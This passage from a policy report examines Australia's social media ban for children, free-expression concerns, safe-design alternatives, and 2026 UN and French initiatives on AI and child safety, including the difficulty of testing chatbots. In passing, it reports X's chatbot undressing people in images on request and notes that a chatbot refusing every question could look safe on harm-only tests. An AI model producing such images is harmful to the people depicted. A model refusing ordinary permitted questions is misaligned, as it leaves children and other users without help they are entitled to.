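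If a social media ban worked, lonely children might turn to chatbots instead. The Australian survey found no change in how often children used chatbots, but few of them had stopped using social media. Governments that copy the ban should keep measuring children's chatbot use.

### Why many parents want a minimum age

The best argument for a legal limit is that parents can't easily set one alone. A mother who keeps her twelve-year-old off Snapchat may cut him off from classmates who make their plans there. If she gives in, the next family faces more pressure to do the same. A law that applies to everyone can break this cycle even if some children evade it. In Australia, the share of parents who felt pressure to allow what others allow fell from 23 to 17 per cent, an early sign of this effect. One child aged 10 to 12 told researchers that the law "took the pressure off having what everyone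 else has".

Supporters also argue that the harm is too common to wait for companies to reform themselves. The eClinicalMedicine editorial cites research commissioned by the Australian government in which more than half of children aged 10 to 15 had experienced cyberbullying and about 14 per cent had experienced grooming behaviour. Companies that earn money from attention have little reason to make their platforms less absorbing, and a regulator can check more easily whether a twelve-year-old has an account than whether a recommendation algorithm is safe. As for evasion, the government has compared the ban to minimum drinking ages (iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026)), which are useful even though many teenagers drink.

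The point about peer pressure is strong, but the figures on harm are less convincing because they measure what children have experienced, not how much of it a ban would prevent. A bully can move to a group chat, which the law doesn't cover, and the regulator's survey found that children were already messaging more often. The evidence on mental health is also weak. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that overviews of the research have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health. Some children could still be seriously harmed even if the average association is small.

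The ban may also harm the parents it is meant to help. The share of parents who didn't know their child was using social media rose by ten percentage points, and some of them may have assumed that the law had worked. A girl who receives a threat over a fake nude on an account she isn't supposed to have may be less willing to tell her parents.

### Freedom of expression

Children have a right to speak as well as to read. Under the Australian ban, they can still watch many things, but without an account they generally can't post, comment or organise. In May 2026, four international experts on free expression, from the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, wrote in their *Joint Declaration on the Right to Freedom of Expression* that blanket bans "may have a disproportionate impact",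 especially on children without offline alternatives. A deaf fourteen-year-old whose signing friends all live hours away would be an example.

The experts apply the usual three-part test to age limits rather than calling them all unlawful. A restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. Australia's ban clearly passes the first part, and protecting children is a legitimate aim. The dispute is about the third part, mainly whether safer platforms could protect children equally well without excluding them. The experts also want age assurance to respect privacy and avoid discrimination, with particular attention to its impact on vulnerable groups. They warn that some parents are abusive, so parental authority shouldn't cut children off from independent help.

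The UN human rights office holds a similar position. It co-signed the Joint Statement, which sets conditions on age assurance and on restricting information. Teraz.sk's *OSN* (2026) reports that the office's head, Volker Türk, wrote on X in August 2026 that children shouldn't have to wait for a court case to be safe online. The article's headline calls for social networks designed to keep children safe. That approach puts the main responsibility on companies but doesn't rule out a minimum age.

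Australia's High Court heard two challenges to the law in November. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, argues that the ban violates the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution. Reddit makes a similar argument and adds that it doesn't belong in the same category as the other platforms (ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026)). The government accepts that the law burdens political communication but says the need to protect children justifies the burden, according to MLex's *Reddit's court challenge sees Australian government defend teen social media ban*. The ruling won't settle what the Convention requires, because the challenges rest on the Australian constitution.

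### Safe design, and what Emma asked for

Many children's organisations would rather change the platforms than ban children from them. In 2026 more than 170 organisations and experts urged the European Commission to put safe design before blanket age bans, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026). They want companies to assess risks and obtain certification before offering a service to children, and to make it private and safe by default. A ban for under-16s doesn't protect children once they turn 16 and get access to the same product. It also removes a company's reason to improve the product for younger children, because officially they don't use it. The *Joint Declaration* lists specific improvements, including private accounts by default and an end to features that encourage compulsive use, such as infinite scrolling.

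Supporters of a ban can object that campaigners have asked for safe design for years and companies have delivered little of it. "Safe" is also much harder to define in court than "under 16", and they can reasonably say that children shouldn't have to use dangerous products while lawyers argue about the definition. Requiring certification before release would answer this better than voluntary promises, because a dispute over safety would then delay the product and cost the company money instead of putting children at risk.

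According to Krause, Emma asked at the launch in Geneva for a child protection mode, a middle option between excluding children and giving them the adult product. Such a mode might block messages from strangers, switch off infinite scrolling and keep a chatbot from playing a romantic partner, while still letting the child post, search and ask questions. Some chatbots already have modes for teenagers, though their prospects are mixed.

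A service with a protected mode still needs age checks, but mistakes in those checks do much less harm. In the example with 1,000 users, the 40 people wrongly taken for children would get a tamer version of the service instead of losing access. The 20 children who pass as older would still get the adult version, but the company could make the check stricter to catch more of them, with little inconvenience to everyone else. It could even give everyone the protected version by default and ask for proof of age only from users who want riskier features. Most people would then avoid a check, as long as the protected version is good enough that they are happy to stay in it.

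Children who want the adult version will still lie about their age, as many Australian children have. A protected mode gives them less reason to lie than a ban does, because it lets them keep their friends and their account. It seems the better starting point for social media and general chatbots. A strict age limit makes more sense for products whose main purpose is unsuitable for children, such as a chatbot sold as a sexual partner.

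### What would settle the dispute

Researchers first need to find out whether platforms can enforce an age limit at all, and several follow-ups will help. Barnes and colleagues planned to question their participants again in December 2026. The Australian regulator scheduled its one-year survey for November and December, and another for a year later. It recruited more than 4,000 children before the ban, so these larger surveys should detect effects that the early ones missed. The government must also begin an independent review of the law within two years of it taking effect. Researchers should also count the people over 16 whom the checks wrongly block, a figure missing from the regulator's first report.

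If most under-16s do lose their accounts, researchers can ask whether they are better off. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes*, plan to survey young Australians in four waves to look for changes in mental health and thinking skills. Such a study can't easily separate the effects of the ban from the effects of everything else that happens as children grow up, because the ban applies to the whole country at once. It could help to compare countries with different age limits. If France bans under-15s and Australia bans under-16s, researchers can compare fifteen-year-olds in the two countries before and after each law takes effect.

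It would be most useful to compare a ban with a protected mode, because the legal question is whether a milder measure would work as well. A platform could introduce the protected mode for randomly chosen groups of teenagers, and independent researchers could compare bullying, contact from strangers, sleep and mood between groups with and without it. If the protected groups did about as well as children in a country with a working ban, it would be hard to argue that the ban was necessary. If they did much worse, critics of the ban would have to explain why children should accept the worse outcomes.

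Even perfect data would not settle all of the disagreement. Suppose a ban prevented a few cases of sexual extortion for every 10,000 children but took away all of their accounts. A victim's parent and a fifteen-year-old who runs a popular channel about birds could accept the same figures and still disagree about the law. The Convention gives both children rights but doesn't specify how to weigh them, so legislators have to decide, and under article 12 they should hear from children first. In each of its first two surveys, the Australian regulator asked parents whether they supported the ban but did not ask their children.

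## Has the Joint Statement changed what governments and companies do?

The Joint Statement has probably changed little so far. AI and children became a regular subject at international meetings in 2026, and some of the new promises go further than the Joint Statement. But the governments and UN officials who made them usually appeal to the Convention and don't mention the Joint Statement. Campaigners have used it more.

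The Joint Statement's influence is hard to trace because most of its ideas also appear in the Convention, General comment No. 25 or UNICEF's guidance. A government that starts requiring child rights impact assessments could have taken the idea from any of them. A policy that cites the Joint Statement directly would be better evidence of its influence than one that only resembles it.

### The Global Dialogue and the AI Child Safety Pledge

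The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* describes it as a forum for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. InternetUA's *Гутерреш закликав розробити глобальні правила для ШІ* (2026) ("Guterres calls for global rules for AI"), relaying Reuters, reports that its purpose was not to prepare a treaty.

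UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting by calling for an AI Child Safety Pledge. He compared AI with toys and medicines, which must pass tests before they reach children (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He proposed three rules for any AI system that a child can access.

| Rule in the pledge | Nearest request in the Joint Statement | What the pledge would add |
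|---|---|---|
| No release without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight | Companies assess risks and stress-test their models (3e, 4g) | Release depends on testing, and outsiders oversee it |
| No AI-made sexual images of children, and companies detect, report and remove any that appear | Governments make such images a crime (4b) | A direct promise from companies |
| When a child shows signs of distress, the system stops and connects the child to a person | Designers guard against unhealthy attachment (4f), and governments provide trained psychologists and social workers (4k) | A handover from the chatbot to a person |

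The first rule goes furthest beyond the Joint Statement, which doesn't make release depend on testing. But Guterres didn't say who would oversee the tests or what would count as failing. His wording also covers almost everything online that doesn't check ages. A company could avoid the tests by keeping children out, but that would bring back the problems of age checks.

The second rule adds the least because American companies already have to report suspected abuse material. In April 2024, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies also promised to fight AI-generated abuse material, according to The Star's *Tech giants agree to child safety principles around generative AI* (2024). They signed principles drawn up by the charities Thorn and All Tech Is Human.

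The third rule needs more thought. A chatbot that stops at the first sign of distress could leave a child alone until somebody answers the phone, so it would be safer if it kept talking, within limits, until a person is on the line. The rule would also require a lot of people to answer calls. UNICEF's surveys suggest that more than two million children in ten countries had asked AI about something that worried them. If one in ten of them needed to talk to a person, helplines would have to handle over 200,000 extra conversations.

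Guterres said the pledge built on work by the UN, its member states and others, but he did not name the Joint Statement. 5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit* says he echoed the Joint Statement's call for independent testing before AI reaches children, but the Joint Statement contains no such requirement. Guterres also went further on weapons by asking for a ban in international law on machines that select and kill people without human control. The signers of the Joint Statement asked only for people to keep close control.

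It isn't clear who is supposed to adopt the pledge. The rules are for companies, but Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted nations to adopt it. Web and news searches for the pledge by name found no separate text and no company that had signed it.

### The coalition

On the second day of the Dialogue, governments and UN bodies launched the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. Nine of its first seventeen countries were EU members: Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain. The others were Brazil, Canada and El Salvador in the Americas, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea in Asia, and Kenya and Morocco in Africa. Slovakia was not among them, and neither were the United States and China, where most leading AI developers are based.

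The coalition's members promise to develop AI that is safe, trustworthy and respectful of children's rights, according to the Spanish government's account, La Moncloa's *Spain, together with around twenty countries and organisations, launches the International Coalition* (2026). They also promise to cooperate, exchange good practice, and make sure children's views inform how people design, use and govern the AI systems that affect them. These promises repeat the Joint Statement in more general terms. Most governments don't build chatbots, so the promise to develop safe AI means little unless they also place requirements on the companies that do.

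UN News' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* describes including children's views as a legal obligation, not just a consultation exercise. That obligation comes from article 12 of the Convention, which already bound all seventeen countries.

Several parties have claimed credit for the coalition. La Moncloa calls it a Spanish initiative with support from France, Kenya and the EU. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) traces it to France's presidency of the G7, and 5Rights describes the governments' new commitments as a direct outcome of its own campaign. Neither government's account mentions the Joint Statement, although coalition members ITU, UNICEF, UNESCO and the UN human rights office had co-signed it.

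Few countries seem to have joined later. The French list, published three days after the launch, has eighteen names because it includes Malta, but UN News still counted seventeen in September. UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) names Sweden as a supporter, though Sweden is on neither list. Slovakia is also missing from the French one. Radio Prague International's *Czech Republic joins initiative to protect children from risks of AI* (2026) reported the Czech Republic as a new member in September, although it had been on the list since July.

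The coalition is supposed to include technology companies, but none appears on either list. UNICEF reports that the members will develop practical guidance, share evidence and help governments carry out their promises. The next Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, would be a natural time to ask for the guidance.

### New York and Paris

The leaders of France, Spain, Kenya and Australia co-chaired a meeting on children and AI in New York on 22 September, during the UN General Assembly. La Prensa's *Macron, Sánchez y Albanese piden regular la IA para niños* (2026) ("Macron, Sánchez and Albanese call for regulation of AI for children") reports that they demanded urgent international limits on AI. *Sánchez reclama una alianza global para una IA responsable* (Mosos Franco, 2026) reports that the Spanish prime minister wanted a global alliance for responsible AI to stand up to "tecnoligarcas"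 (tech oligarchs). These calls for action did not create new obligations.

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned that "voluntary commitments are not enough", according to Global Issues' *‘Ask us first’* (2026), and said companies should assess human rights risks before a product reaches the market. He also presented a survey of more than 1,000 children in 49 countries, who worried about fake images, the misuse of their data and AI replacing real relationships. The survey averaged about 20 children per country, so it is better evidence of what worries children than of how common each worry is.

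French president Emmanuel Macron went further in November and called for a ban on AI wherever it threatens children, as Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026) reports. On 10 November his office, the Élysée, published *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), a charter for safer AI for children that carries the coalition's name. It sets out common principles and a commitment to independent research, with annexes on how to organise the research, evaluate AI systems and communicate the results.

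Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026), on the summit where Macron presented this work, reports concrete commitments to test and evaluate AI tools "destinés aux enfants" (meant for children) beforehand. Testing beforehand adds to the Joint Statement, but the commitments cover much less than Guterres's pledge. A talking toy or a school tutor is meant for children, while a general chatbot usually isn't, even if millions of children use it for homework. If the commitments stop at tools meant for children, they leave out many of the products in the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths.

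It isn't clear which companies, if any, have accepted the charter, and signatures on other texts are easily mistaken for signatures on it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. That declaration is about the safety of the most advanced models, not about children. The Paris Peace Forum's *Children First Declaration* (2026), issued the next day, is largely about investing in children's health, nutrition and education, and mentions the digital world in passing. *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (The National, 2026) describes the United Arab Emirates as one of dozens of signatories to a French-led declaration, which could be the charter or another of that week's texts.

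Guterres went further still on 23 November, when he urged states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) does not mention children. If states start negotiating, children's organisations will have to make sure that children's rights aren't left to a separate declaration.

### How would anyone prove that a chatbot is safe for children?

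Guterres's pledge and the French charter both depend on tests that barely exist. UNICEF and others have started working on this. On 23 September, UNICEF, the UN human rights office and Humane Intelligence, which works on AI evaluation, held an event in New York that also marked the launch of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation. UNICEF's *Putting children at the centre of independent AI evaluation* (2026) explains that most existing evaluations were designed without children in mind.

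Testing models is difficult partly because children differ so much in age, language, culture and circumstances. For example, "How can I lose weight fast?" calls for different answers to a nine-year-old and a seventeen-year-old, and a model may recognise a worrying message in English but miss it in Swahili. A test with 100 conversations for each of four age groups in each of twenty languages would already need 8,000 conversations for each version of the model. Software could run and grade most of them overnight, but people who know children would have to write the questions and check a sample of the grades.

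Even a large test can't prove that a chatbot is safe. If it gives no dangerous answer to 3,000 test messages, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar messages. If children send a million such messages a month, this could still mean close to 1,000 dangerous answers a month. A demand to "prove it is safe" can therefore only mean showing that failures are rarer than an agreed limit, and somebody has to set that limit. Regulators similarly approve drugs with known side effects if the benefits are large enough.

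Evaluations need to measure benefits too, because a chatbot that refused every question would do very well on a test of harm alone. Lily Caprani, UNICEF's head of global advocacy, said at the event that evaluations should look at whether children are learning and flourishing as well as whether they come to harm.

This work is probably the best example of co-signatories acting on their own recommendations, because the Joint Statement asks UN bodies to produce more guidance and companies to test their models. But UNICEF had been working on AI for children since at least 2020, so it might have done this work anyway.

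### What companies say

Cosmas Zavazava of ITU has said companies worry that rules to protect children will hold back innovation. Guterres answered this objection in Geneva, arguing that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because society holds the makers to account. The comparison only partly reassures companies, since new medicines can take years to reach patients. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks could accommodate a day of testing, but not a year.

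UNICEF's *From principles to practice* describes a more specific problem that participants raised in discussions about applying children's rights to AI. Many products serve adults and children on the same account or family tablet, and strong protections for children can make them less useful to adults. Californian business groups made a similar complaint about Adam's Law. This objection is better than the general one about innovation because the drawback is real and it is clear whom it would affect. A protected mode would reduce the drawback.

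Companies have been willing to sign general promises, such as the 2024 principles. According to Media India, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Hugging Face have also pledged support for a coalition on AI and childhood, separate from the one launched in July, that UNICEF, UNESCO and 5Rights back. But these promises cover only the companies that make them. The Star does not list X among the signatories of the 2024 principles, and less than two years later X's chatbot was undressing people in images on request.

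Stanciuc reports that the signatories of the Paris Call promised outside testing of advanced models, though without shared limits on risk. That promise makes it harder for them to reject outside testing of products that children use. If outsiders can check whether a model is dangerous to the public, they can also check how it answers a thirteen-year-old who has stopped eating. This argument is weaker for Google and Meta, two of the companies whose products children use most, because they did not sign the Paris Call.

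Save the Children reports that Leanda Barrington Leach, who runs 5Rights, thinks the underlying problem is that companies earn more from speed, engagement and data than from safety. That seems right, and it limits what any pledge can do. A company that delays a product for six months to test it may lose users to one that doesn't. A law that applies to both would remove that disadvantage, so careful companies have a reason to want one.

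### "It is doing it"

The main criticism of all these declarations came from more than 120 organisations and experts in July, just before the Dialogue. In a statement coordinated by 5Rights Foundation, they complained that children remained largely absent from national AI strategies even though there was no shortage of principles. "The challenge is no longer knowing what to do," they wrote. "It is doing it." They called on governments to put ten demands into law.

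| Demand | Do they cite the Joint Statement for it? |
|---|---|
| Make companies show that systems affecting children are safe before sale | Yes |
| Ban manipulative design and restrict training on children's data | Yes, on training data |
| Hold companies accountable when their products violate children's rights | No |
| End unlawful digital surveillance, especially in schools, care and commerce | No |
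| Enforce high standards throughout the life of an AI system | Yes |
| Close loopholes between countries and between types of AI | No |
| Have companies explain their terms in language children understand | No |
| Give children and parents prompt remedies | Yes |
| Involve children in designing and governing AI | Yes |
| Teach children and adults how AI works and how companies profit from it | No |

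The campaigners cite the Joint Statement for five of the ten demands and General comment No. 25 for all ten. They could have cited the Joint Statement more often, since it also covers accountability and AI literacy. Even the Joint Statement's strongest supporters seem to find the older general comment more useful, perhaps because it is more detailed and is the Committee's official reading of the treaty.

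Their criticism is mostly fair. Governments don't need another conference to make AI-generated abuse images a crime, and many have not yet done so. But in some areas people don't know what to do. Nobody has shown that a social media ban improves children's lives, and there is no agreed test of whether a chatbot is safe for them. The demand for proof before sale depends on having such a test, so the slow work on evaluation is part of "doing it".

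### What a non-binding text can do

The best argument for non-binding texts is that they can be produced quickly. The Joint Statement took about sixteen months from first suggestion to launch. Once adopted, a treaty such as the UN's cybercrime convention still needs ratifications before it binds anyone.

They also give people in different countries common wording to use. Groups from Bangladesh, Chile and Nigeria signed the July statement, and each can quote the same paragraphs to its own government. A ministry that wants to regulate AI can copy a recommendation that UNICEF and the UN human rights office have already endorsed, and avoid an argument about whether the idea is extreme.

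Courts can also use texts of this kind. Scotland's 2024 Act on the Convention lets judges take the Committee's general comments into account when they interpret children's rights. The Joint Statement is not a general comment, so it would probably carry less weight, but a lawyer could point out that the Committee co-signed it.

France's 2017 law on human rights abuses by large companies is a good precedent for a law following a non-binding text. It is close to what the UN Guiding Principles had asked for six years earlier. But most countries never passed a similar law, and a child who was ten at the launch of the Joint Statement would be sixteen after the same wait. Signing a declaration can also delay legislation if a government then treats the matter as settled.

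No law, national strategy, company policy or Committee review is known to cite the Joint Statement. The campaigners had good reason to publicize such a citation in July, but they didn't mention one. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a citation in a ministry's consultation paper or a company's policy document could easily go unnoticed. California's Adam's Law resembles points 4a and 4f, but state lawmakers had passed a bill on the same subject before the launch in Geneva.

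The Committee was already asking about AI in its reviews before the Joint Statement was launched, so another such question would not show that the Joint Statement had any effect. Stronger evidence would be the Committee asking a government about something specific to the Joint Statement, such as safeguards against emotional attachment to chatbots, and then recommending a law on it.
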